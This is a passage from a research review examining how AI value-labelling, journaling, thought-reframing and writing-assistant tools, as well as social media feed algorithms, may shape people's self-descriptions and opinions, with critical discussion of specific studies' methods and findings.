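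If a conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model can output "no data", and the formula leaves that rating out. The message "The bus was late again" would therefore have no effect on the benevolence score. If the model instead rated it 1, with the same weight as the taxi message, the score would fall from 4.4 to 3.9. The "no data" option addresses the mistake in the national security case, where VAPT treated a lack of evidence as grounds for a low score.

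The "no data" option works only if the model uses it. In tests on the researchers' own chats, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.2, a stronger OpenAI model. In about two thirds of the cases where Gemma gave a 1, GPT-5.2 had answered "no data". Clearer instructions reduced Gemma's share of 1s to 20%, which is still high. Unlike a residual category, the option records only that a conversation had nothing to do with tradition, not what else the person cared about in it.

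The software also groups relationships with similar profiles and makes an "archetype card" for each group. It finds the values that the person shows noticeably more or less in that group than she usually does. Gemma turns these differences into a name and a short evocative description, modelled on the oracle cards people use for self-reflection, and an image model illustrates the card. Because the card describes a type of person and leaves out the numbers, it is the part of the system most open to the Barnum effect. It could also mislead because it compares the person with her own average. Someone who hardly ever shows power could get a card about taking command if she shows slightly more of it with one group of friends.

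Participants paid more attention to the scores and the conversations behind them than to the cards. Koo and colleagues note that most participants had technical backgrounds. The cards might matter more to people who dislike charts.

### What the matching figures measure

The researchers first tested whether the profiles differed enough to tell relationships apart. They built an average profile for each chat log from 70% of its conversations, then had a program match conversations from the remaining 30% to the closest profile. The program chose the right log 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and did better than chance for 16 of the 18 people.

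The profiles therefore contain some information about whom a person is talking to, although most individual matches were wrong. That information may not reflect the person's deeper values. One participant's high achievement score came from a group devoted to speedrunning, or finishing video games as fast as possible. People in that group would talk about doing better even if achievement didn't matter much to them elsewhere.

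The second test compared the software's results with people's own views. Before seeing their profiles, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I show more power toward my project group than toward my friends". Excluding neutral answers, their answers matched the software's results on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because participants answered first, the software couldn't have influenced them, which makes this better evidence than asking people whether a finished chart looks right.

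This figure measures accuracy only on questions chosen using the software's own results, not its accuracy in general. Someone with four chat logs has six pairs of relationships to compare on ten values, or 60 possible questions. The researchers kept only the statistically significant differences, then asked about the ten largest. If the software did no better than a coin toss on the other 50 comparisons, its overall accuracy would be about 54%. The true figure could be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

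Koo and colleagues chose large differences because people are poor judges of small variations in how they come across. If the software and the user disagreed about a small one, it would be unclear which was wrong. But an app that displays all ten values for every relationship will also show many small differences, and users may take these just as seriously.

Shared expectations could also explain some of the agreement. Most people would guess that a student shows more conformity to her adviser than to her friends, and so would a language model that could tell from the messages who was who. To check this, the researchers could ask strangers to answer the same questions knowing only the labels "adviser" and "friends". If the strangers were right nearly 70% of the time, the chat logs would have added little.

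### Insight or borrowed vocabulary

Koo and colleagues report that participants used the vocabulary of values to revise their assessments of themselves. This finding bears most directly on whether fixed categories change what people believe, but it is based on interviews rather than a measured change.

Some of the cases look like insight. One woman was surprised by her high self-direction score with her boss. She read the conversations behind it and realised how much freedom he gave her to choose her own path. This was a specific belief that she could check against what he had written, so she had done more than accept the label. A man who led one group project and was an ordinary member of another saw more power and less benevolence in the first, and connected this to what each role had required of him.

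Participants also rejected labels. The model described one man's push to finish a task as concern for the group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another said that a low universalism score with his mother came from a joke. People who were only absorbing the system's terms would probably not have argued with it.

Other cases fit the idea that people adopted the system's terms. A participant whose benevolence towards a close friend had risen over time linked this to their becoming more formal with each other. He concluded that "our friendship would be better if we were less benevolent towards each other". In Schwartz's sense, that would mean caring less about each other, which he surely didn't want. He seems to have adopted the word but used it to mean politeness. Another man found that some results were the opposite of his earlier answers, but said he couldn't dispute the logic.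 He may have remembered conversations he had overlooked, or he may have deferred to an explanation that sounded reasonable.

The procedure also made people likely to use words such as "self-direction". Within about an hour, they completed a values questionnaire, compared their relationships on Schwartz's values, explored charts with those values as headings and answered an interviewer's questions about them. They took the questionnaire only once, before seeing the dashboard, so there is no later score to compare it with.

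Several kinds of data could help to separate the two readings:

| What researchers could do | Expected if people gain insight | Expected if they adopt the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two values in some people's profiles, and tell them afterwards | They notice the error or find evidence against it | They explain the false result as readily as a true one |
| Ask the boss or friend to describe the relationship | The participant's revised view is closer to the other person's | It is no closer than before |
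| Score the same chats with a different list for half the group | Both halves learn similar things in different words | Each half discovers what its own list names |
| Ask for a description in their own words a month later | They describe the relationship differently and can give examples | They repeat the labels or return to their old description |

Another group could reread their old conversations without scores, since much of the benefit may come from seeing two years of messages to one's mother in one place. If that group learned as much as the people shown scores, the categories would have done little more than help people find the messages.

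Both readings can be true of the same person. The woman with the easy-going boss needed a word like "self-direction" to make her go back to the messages. The label would do harm if she stopped there and began to describe every pleasant week at work as self-direction, including weeks when she just liked her colleagues.

### A circle the model may have drawn itself

Koo and colleagues found that their software's ratings of 5,869 conversations followed the pattern of Schwartz's circle. The average correlation fell steadily from 0.26 between neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, to −0.17 between opposite ones, such as stimulation and conformity. They regard this as a check that the ratings fit the theory.

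However, this pattern could have come from the model rather than the participants. The model's instructions described it as a psychology assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory and gave it his definitions of the ten values. Its training data almost certainly included descriptions of the circle. It also rated all ten values in a single response, so a high rating for tradition could have influenced its later rating for conformity. Some definitions also overlap. Tradition involves respect for customs and conformity involves not violating social norms, so even a reader who had never heard of Schwartz would often give them similar scores.

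The circle therefore has three possible sources: people's conversations, the wording of the definitions, and the model's knowledge of the theory. Schwartz's own evidence came from questionnaires, and most respondents had presumably never heard of the circle. Comparing several models would not show which source produced it. In the researchers' tests, 12 models ranked a person's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but all of them had probably been trained on text about the theory.

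Researchers could test this better by asking the model for one value at a time, in separate requests that do not mention Schwartz. They could also tell the model about a false circle, in which tradition is next to stimulation, and see whether the correlations change to match it. Or they could give it conversations made of randomly mixed messages from different people. If the circle still appeared as strongly, it could not have come from any one person's priorities.

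The consistency of VAPT's answers also doesn't show that they are accurate, because a model that can detect which questions are related can answer them consistently and still be wrong about the person. Yun and colleagues report that the AI's answers to the three questions about each value were about as consistent with one another as people's answers, and more consistent for eight of the nineteen values. They suggest that chats can therefore yield measurements comparable to a questionnaire's.

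This matters because the charts seem to show users trade-offs. Our writer might see her achievement score fall as her benevolence score rises, and conclude that looking after her mother is keeping her from having a career. That could be true, but the chart would be poor evidence if the model tends to lower one score whenever it raises the other.

### Values written in conversation

A different approach starts without a list of values and helps each person describe what matters to her. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment (2026)* borrows a distinction from anthropology between "thin" values, which are bare abstractions such as "benevolence", and "thick" ones, which include people's purposes and the social setting, such as "being there on Sundays, because that's when Mum talks about Dad".

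Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect thick values from 500 Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, sex and politics. They wanted to guide the behaviour of AI models, not to help people understand themselves. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what a good reply should consider. GPT-4 then interviewed them about choices in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them. From the answers it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and participants could ask for changes.

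The format makes finer distinctions than a one-word label. For example, "honesty" became several cards, one about matching one's claims to the evidence, another about noticing how the listener might misunderstand, and a third about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on this work, argues that simpler ways of asking tend to collect blanket statements such as "pro-life", which reveal little about how a person makes choices.

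The whole interview process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. Most (89.1%) felt the process represented them well, and participants said they left with a clearer idea of what was important to them. The Barnum effect may again explain some of this, since nobody had to pick their own card out of a set.

To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues built a "moral graph". GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway the voters, and they wrote the instructions so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

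The software still has influence without the list, because the interviewer now has more. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After asking about her faith and her past, GPT-4 gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging people in false religions. GPT-4 replied that the card would apply only to her own conversations, although the study's purpose was to combine everyone's values to guide a model. She finally accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", a condition it did not contain.

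The cards also became more like a fixed list as the study went on. After GPT-4 wrote a new card, the software looked for an existing one that seemed to express the same value. If it found one, the participant saw that card instead of the one from her own interview. In a later check, 95% of people said the merged card represented them well. They may have shared a value with a stranger, but they also readily accepted wording that came from somebody else's conversation.

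Koo and colleagues defend fixed lists, arguing that comparison needs a common standard. If an app wrote a new card for our writer every month, she could not easily tell whether she had changed or the wording had. Their participants also added some of the missing detail themselves. One woman compared her security scores in two work relationships and found that one reflected cautious requests for permission, while the other reflected worries about data privacy. She could discover this only because the dashboard let her open the conversations behind the scores. A journaling app could use a fixed list for comparisons over time and ask the writer to say in her own words what each label meant in a particular entry.

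### Thirty-eight young people

VAPT and Value Faces had 38 participants in total, recruited largely through personal networks and university contacts. The average age in VAPT was 23, and the median age in Value Faces was 19.5. People around these ages are often still deciding what they want, so a profile might sway them more than it would a 50-year-old. Their values are also likely to change even without a profile, which makes a comparison group especially important.

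Both studies also used chats rather than journal entries. VAPT participants talked to a bot that tried to keep them interested. In Value Faces, people chose which chats to upload, and some in the pilot sessions held back the most sensitive ones. Several had their important conversations by phone or in person. A journal might contain more of what people care about, and its writer might find an inference from it harder to dismiss.

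Participants in both studies knew that researchers wanted their opinion of the AI, and discussed its results with an interviewer. Someone glancing at a weekly summary will check much less. The studies also used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer errors but write more convincing reasons for those that remained.

The 500 people in the values card study were a much better sample, but they too gave their opinions around the time they took part. None of the three studies reports going back to participants months later. One woman in Value Faces noticed that she apologised a lot in messages to her parents, connected this with a low self-direction score and said she might check for apologies next time. A short follow-up could have shown whether she did, and whether she still saw the apologising as a lack of self-direction or just as good manners.

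## Trials of AI tools for journaling, reframing thoughts and writing

Other researchers have given people AI tools for working on their own thoughts and opinions. Unlike the studies of VAPT and Value Faces, the larger studies randomly varied what the tool did, so they are better evidence of cause and effect, though mostly for effects over a few minutes.

### Naming a thinking trap

*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool for cognitive restructuring. In this technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, people look for errors in an upsetting thought and then write a more balanced version, called a reframe. The researchers offered the tool to people visiting Mental Health America, a large mental health website.

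A user types a thought such as "I'll never complete my PhD", describes what led to it and rates the strength of her emotion from 1 to 10. A version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then ranks 13 thinking traps by how well they fit, for example 70% for catastrophizing, 23% for fortune telling and 7% for overgeneralizing. After she selects one or more traps, the model suggests three reframes, and she edits one or writes her own. The exercise takes about five minutes.

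43,347 people agreed to take part, and 15,531 of them completed the survey at the end. In the main analysis of 1,922 people, 68% said their negative emotion had weakened, 25% reported no change and 8% said it had become stronger. The average drop was 1.9 points. About two thirds said the reframe had helped them deal with the thought.

These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the tool, because everyone in the analysis had used it. An upsetting thought often loses some of its force within five minutes anyway, especially when people look for help at their worst moment. People who found the tool useless may also have been among the 64% who left before the survey.

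Sharma and colleagues also ran randomised comparisons, in which only half of the users got a particular feature:

| Feature | People | Result for those who got it |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the situation behind the thought | 1,636 | Slightly more helpful reframes (3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.22) |
| A question about their emotion | 4,016 | Slightly less believable reframes (3.72, compared with 3.87) |
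| Definitions and examples of the traps, with tips | 1,850 | No significant difference |
| An option to ask for further suggestions | 2,165 | A larger drop in negative emotion (2.19 points, compared with 1.77) |
| Simpler, more casual suggestions, ages 13–14 | 148 | More helpful reframes (3.17, compared with 2.77) |
| The same, ages 15–17 | 174 | More helpful reframes (3.19, compared with 2.76) |

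The option to ask for further suggestions made no significant difference to the other four outcomes. With five outcomes, chance alone could produce at least one result this strong in about 9% of such experiments. The statistical evidence is stronger for the question about emotion. The researchers suspect that people expected the suggestions to reflect the emotion they had named, which the model ignored. The result also fits Nook and colleagues' finding that naming an emotion makes it harder to reinterpret.

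The comparison in the third row matters most for fixed categories. Explaining the traps had no detectable effect on any outcome, including whether people felt they had learned to handle negative thoughts, even though users wrote that they liked the explanations. But both groups saw the names of the traps. No version left out the list, replaced it with another or asked people to say in their own words what was wrong with the thought. The categories may have helped people feel better, or reading three kinder versions of what they had written may have helped just as much without them.

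### The case for a list of traps

Even so, this is one of the best uses of a fixed list. People who tried early versions of the tool said they struggled to work out which distortion they were using. With the list, they can look for specific distortions and get advice on each one. Someone who picks "mind reading", for instance, learns that she could ask the other person what they are thinking. Cognitive behavioural therapy, on which the list is based, also has much more evidence in its favour than any chart of values. Sharma and colleagues cite reviews that found it at least as effective as other psychological therapies or psychiatric medication.

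The categories also describe thoughts, which can pass, rather than people. One of the 13 traps is "labeling", or "defining a person based on one action or characteristic". Calling our journal writer "caring" because of one decision would be a flattering example. The list includes a residual category, "negative feeling or emotion", for thoughts that contain no mistake, such as "I am feeling lonely".

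The list still reflects value judgements. If our writer typed "I should be with my mother every Sunday", the tool might well suggest "should statements", which it defines as setting unrealistic expectations for yourself. Its tip is to think about where those expectations came from. This could be a relief to someone worn out by guilt, but someone who sees looking after a parent as a duty would read that one of her values is an error. She could choose a different trap, but Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4's suggestions showed how readily people accept a model's labels, and the first choice of the tool's own model was right only 63% of the time in tests.

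Some groups found their reframes less helpful. People under 18 rated them 2.87 on average, compared with 3.19 overall, and men rated them 2.95. But men's negative emotions fell about as much as women's, so it is not clear that the tool helped them less. People with worries about work or parenting did better than average. People who felt hopeless rated their reframes 2.66, and those who felt lonely rated theirs 2.74. Some users with complicated problems found the suggestions superficial. A thought such as "I feel like no one is with me" may be true, in which case looking for a thinking trap in it is unlikely to help.

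### What AI adds to a journal

Some journaling tools supply wording. In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people write their journals with help from a language model for 10 days. The researchers concluded that participants relied on it too much and often put its emotional expressions before their own. This is direct evidence that people will let an AI describe their feelings in private writing, but weaker evidence about what they came to believe. Someone who accepts the word "bittersweet" may have found exactly what she meant, or she may not have looked for a word of her own.

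The MindScape journaling software gave students questions based on data from their phones. *Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) reanalysed 369 entries that 20 Dartmouth College students wrote during the first six weeks of an eight-week study. The software's prompts covered exercise, sleep, phone use and social contact, and it grouped them according to which data were available. What a phone can measure therefore helped determine what the students reflected on, and phone sensors don't record experiences such as losing one's faith or forgiving a parent.

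Students stated an intention to change in 49.5% of entries responding to prompts that focused on a particular behaviour and invited them to set a goal, compared with 9.3% of entries responding to open-ended prompts. The researchers expected a difference, since only the first kind of prompt asks for goals. A language model classified the entries and agreed with human labels only about 70% of the time in a small check, but the gap is too wide for classification errors alone to explain.

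Mehjabin and colleagues then compared the students' behaviour in the three days before and after each entry. It improved in 45.8% of cases, roughly what random variation would produce. After entries that stated an intention, it improved in 27 of 71 cases (38%), not significantly different from the rate after other entries. Although the type of prompt was a good guide to what students wrote, their entries poorly predicted what they did next. An app that labelled these entries might show a student becoming keener on fitness when only the app's prompts had changed.

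One possible exception was that all eight entries stating an intention related to texting were followed by a rise in incoming messages, compared with about half of the entries without such an intention. But the researchers examined 26 measures of behaviour, so one or two such results could easily be luck. The original MindScape study also reported gains in well-being, but all 20 students got personalised prompts first and generic ones in the last two weeks. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of keeping a journal.

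Newer tools show the result in very different ways. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of 45 studies, includes 13 on journaling systems. One, MoodMonster, picks out emotion words from an entry and generates a picture of a monster from them. Another, CRAFTJAI, turns entries into cartoon characters that represent moods. A monster may be easier to remember than "75% frustration", and it is harder to dispute because it contains no precise claim.

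Other researchers want to use the topics of a journal to recommend activities. *Monitoring students' well-being through journal analysis*, the plan for a study of automated feedback, gives the example of someone who writes about sports and nature but never connects them. Future software could suggest an outdoor sport. Even this harmless-sounding suggestion would treat a gap between two topics as something to fix.

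### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The journaling studies are small, and much of their evidence comes from what people wrote with the AI's help. Experiments on writing assistants have many more participants and measure people's opinions separately from their text.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction.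 Each shift was around a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions.

The effect on the posts themselves was much larger, at about half a standard deviation. An app that infers values from text written with AI help may therefore overestimate how far the writer's views have moved.

Laziness explains some of the effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned towards the view its suggestions supported. Most participants didn't notice the bias. More than half of those whose opinion the assistant contradicted still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

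Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, measured them first in the second of its two experiments. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's stayed the same. Science News reports a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

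In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group read the AI's arguments as a list, then wrote without suggestions. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who saw suggestions as they typed, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Roughly 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, as saying that "nothing helped".

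Warnings may work better when the AI is openly arguing. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people talked to a chatbot about misconceptions, and those who had reason to think it was politically biased found it less persuasive. A user can easily treat a chatbot as an opponent, but it is harder for her to be on guard when an AI finishes a sentence she has just begun, even if she knows where the words came from.

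### Suggested sentences and suggested categories

A suggested sentence leaves the writer much less to decide than a suggested category does. If an app offers the label "security", the writer still has to decide whether security was her reason for refusing the job, something she gave up, or irrelevant. If it offers "I stayed because I was afraid of failing", the reason is already chosen and written in the first person, and she only has to press a key to accept it.

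If a writer accepts an AI-suggested sentence about fear, it becomes part of her journal. The next monthly summary may then list fear as a theme, and the next day's prompt may be about it. A label beside the entry can also influence later prompts, but it leaves her own words unchanged for her to reread. An app that suggests both sentences and labels could end up analysing its own suggestions.

Categories influence writers differently from suggested sentences. A suggested sentence usually appears once, and its bias has a direction, so researchers can test it by giving two groups assistants with opposite views, as Jakesch and colleagues did with social media. The same list of categories can return every evening for years, and it may leave some questions out even if it favours neither side of any question. Comparing opposite assistants doesn't test for such omissions, because both assistants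 keep the writer thinking about social media.

We can't simply apply the half-point shift to labels, then, but a category alone can change a judgement. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's one-word answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. But they knew that the AI had been trained for the task, and people have less to go on when judging strangers' faces than when judging their own experiences.

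Categories might also influence people through what they prompt them to write. One explanation Williams-Ceci gave Dolan is that people infer what they think from what they have written. If so, a label could sway a writer through her own answer to a follow-up question about it, even if the app supplied no sentences. To separate the effects of labels and suggested sentences, an experiment could give some people labels, some suggested sentences, some both and some neither, and ask everyone the same questions.

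### Five design principles

In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose five principles for limiting this kind of influence, so that people remain the ones who interpret their own lives. They draw the principles from Aristotle's ethics and from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the first-person point of view.

The researchers compared six apps with these principles in mind. Day One mostly offers templates and leaves the interpretation to the user. Mindsera automatically produces summaries such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Rosebud has optional prompts but also presents an overview as soon as the user finishes an entry, and Youper has a dashboard of emotional trends. Wysa sends users who mention ongoing stress to a gratitude list, while Replika is a chat companion that adapts to the user's mood. None of the AI tools showed users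 how it reached a particular interpretation. The comparison is based on the researchers' own use of the apps and the companies' materials, and the apps may have changed since.

Kim, Wang and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to initiate reflection themselves always or most of the time, and 13 disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would feel like their own thoughts. Seventeen valued tools that leave room for personal interpretation. Yet 15 found it at least moderately helpful when AI condensed their entries into things like summaries and tags, and only two wanted the AI never to label or interpret what they wrote.

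Preferences are a poor guide to which designs protect people, since most participants in the writing experiments didn't notice they were being influenced. The researchers did not test any of the five principles experimentally, and the tests that come closest were about something else:

| Principle | What it asks of an app | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Let the user begin the reflection and decide what it means | A trial in which trainee teachers made a judgement before or after seeing AI advice |
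| Calibrated responsiveness | Adjust support to the user's state of mind, and step back when she wants to be left alone | Sharma and colleagues found benefits from optional suggestions and from simpler language for teenagers |
| Reflective ambiguity | Leave room for several interpretations | None of these trials compared open interpretations with fixed ones |
| Transparency of mediation | Show how the AI reached its result | Warnings about bias failed, but they did not explain individual suggestions |
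| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | Support growth over the years, in line with the user's values | None of these trials lasted long enough |

The first principle has the most promising support. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes the trial with trainee teachers. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the AI's recommendation, while another saw the recommendation first. The group that judged first was less susceptible to bad advice. The scenarios had correct answers, which a question about someone's values may not. Still, the remedy is easy to apply, and Science News reports that Naaman himself turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

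A journaling app could do the same by hiding its labels until the writer has said what she thinks the entry is about. That would protect her first interpretation, but perhaps not the one she settles on after seeing the label.

### No long trial of labels

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different taxonomies, or to the same tool with and without labels, and then followed them for weeks or months. The DiaryMate study lasted 10 days and MindScape eight weeks, but neither had such groups. Sharma's and Jakesch's experiments randomly assigned people to groups, but each lasted a single session. Seah and Coifman's two-week study of emotion words and Rokeach's much longer experiment come closer to this design, but neither used software to label what people wrote.

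Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose labels changed how people described themselves by a fifth of a standard deviation, the same size of effect that the assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment had on opinions. Researchers would then need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 64% dropped out, as in Sharma's study, they would have to start with about 1,100 per group, or 3,300 for a trial comparing a fixed list, free descriptions and no labels. That is far more than the 24 people who used DiaryMate, but less than a tenth of the number who agreed to try the thinking-trap tool. More people would probably drop out over several months, so researchers could need to recruit more than 3,300.

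What a trial measures matters as much as its size. Sharma and colleagues suggest testing whether people use the skill in daily life by asking if they have caught themselves in a negative thought, recognised the pattern and reframed it at the time. In a trial of value labels, researchers could ask people once a month to describe a recent decision in their own words, without opening the app. Readers who don't know which version each person used could then judge what the descriptions leave out.

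## Evidence from deployed feeds and voting advice websites

Researchers have run experiments with thousands of people on social media feeds and voting advice websites, and some of the experiments lasted months. A feed chooses what someone sees and seldom gives a reason. A voting advice website is more like a journaling app, because it asks people about a fixed list of statements and then shows them where they stand. Nearly all of these experiments measured political opinions or votes, so they provide only indirect evidence about what people value in their own lives.

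### Experiments on political feeds

Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta on Facebook and Instagram, which they published in 2023. More than 20,000 users took part on each platform. For three months, some of them had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual feed, in which an algorithm picks and orders the posts. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers detected no change in their political knowledge, their opinions on issues or their feelings about the other party.

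In a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of the users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the feed used for comparison in these studies was not quite the usual one.

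Naijia Liu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 from four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built an imitation of YouTube that showed real videos, and gave some viewers balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on opinions about policy. Exposure was short, so the experiments provide little evidence about what years of such recommendations would do.

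A more targeted change did have an effect. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2025 on a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

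Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both starting and stopping use of an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their policy priorities and views on current events than those who did not switch. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not.

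Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. The estimated effect was 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal of 0.12. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

| Platform | What the researchers changed | Duration | Effect on opinions |
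|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Imitation of YouTube | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Short sessions | Limited |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved up or down | 10 days | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings about the other party |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
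| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |

### How null and positive results can both be right

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off most likely had different effects because people keep following the accounts they started to follow while it was on. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still sees posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

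If so, the Facebook and Instagram experiments tested whether removing an algorithm undoes its effects, not whether it had any. Gauthier and colleagues also mention a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether and became less polarised. That fits their explanation, because those people lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

The explanation is not certain. People might follow conservative activists because their opinions have already shifted. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The effect on opinions seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and the results could differ on another platform or in another year.

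The experiments also measured different things. In a University of St.Gallen summary, the researchers on the X study suggest that opinions about current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Moving only hostile posts also isolates their effect better than replacing a whole ranking does. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained more political and untrustworthy material but less uncivil language, and the effects of these changes could partly cancel out.

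A value such as security is probably more like a political identity than an opinion about a prosecution, so these results give little reason to expect a journaling app to change it within weeks. A feed can also persuade people by showing them new arguments and claims, whereas labelling a journal entry "caring" gives the writer no new information about the world.

The asymmetry is more relevant. In the mathematical models of changing preferences, an influence can last only through the person's preferences. On X, some of the influence lasted through the list of accounts a person followed. The equivalents in a journaling app would be saved goals, favourite prompts and tags. If a company hid its labels from long-standing users for three months and found no change, the labels could still have shaped those users' habits at the start. A better trial would begin with people who have never used the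 app.

### Ranking a feed by values

Another group of experiments uses Schwartz's values to rank the posts in a feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on nineteen values, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The software multiplies each score by that value's weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

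Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A nurse's post about winning an award for looking after patients scores 4 for caring and 5 for achievement, so its total is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. A post about taking soup to a neighbour scores 2 for caring and 0 for achievement, so its total is 2 and it appears higher, even though the model scored it lower for caring. Asking for less achievement therefore also hides some of the caring the user wanted to see.

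In the first experiment, 141 Americans installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own feeds on X. They filled in Schwartz's values questionnaire and then compared pairs of feeds. Both feeds in a pair drew on the same pool of about 270 posts. One showed the 20 posts that ranked highest on a value the person had rated highly, and the other showed the first 20 in X's usual order. People picked out the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, when guessing would give 50%.

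That is a fairly generous test of noticing. The question named the value and defined it, so people knew what to look for. An ordinary user whose feed quietly filled up with posts about achievement would have no such help. Success also depended heavily on the value:

| Value behind the ranking | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Preservation of nature | 100% |
| Caring | 90% |
| Self-directed actions | 62% |
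| Interpersonal conformity | 47% |

This result suggests that users might not notice if a journaling app chose its prompts to favour conformity. It could equally mean that few posts clearly expressed conformity, so the ranking hardly changed what people saw.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The more values they adjusted, the harder they found it to recognise their own feed, though this effect levelled off. Many chose weights in line with their personal values. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with any two posts keeping the same relative order only about 53% of the time on average.

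To make the sliders easier to understand, the researchers renamed Schwartz's categories. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement, power, wealth and reputation, became "Personal Growth". More people would ask for posts about personal growth than for posts about wealth and reputation. If people set the sliders by their headings, their settings partly reflect the researchers' choice of words.

The first experiment measured people's values only beforehand, to decide how to rank the posts. The results show that people can see values in a feed, but not whether the feed changes their own. Someone who already values achievement most and asks for more posts about it could grow more attached to it or tire of such posts. Repeating the questionnaire after a month of use, with a comparison group on the usual feed, would help to settle this.

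*Alexandria* (2025) instead offers a long list of 78 values from several traditions, including Rokeach's and Maslow's, and people combine the ones they want. A long list leaves out less. This one also doesn't arrange values in a circle of opposites, so the software does not treat achievement and caring as opposed from the start, but it also doesn't warn users when two of their choices conflict.

### How the choice of statements changes voting advice

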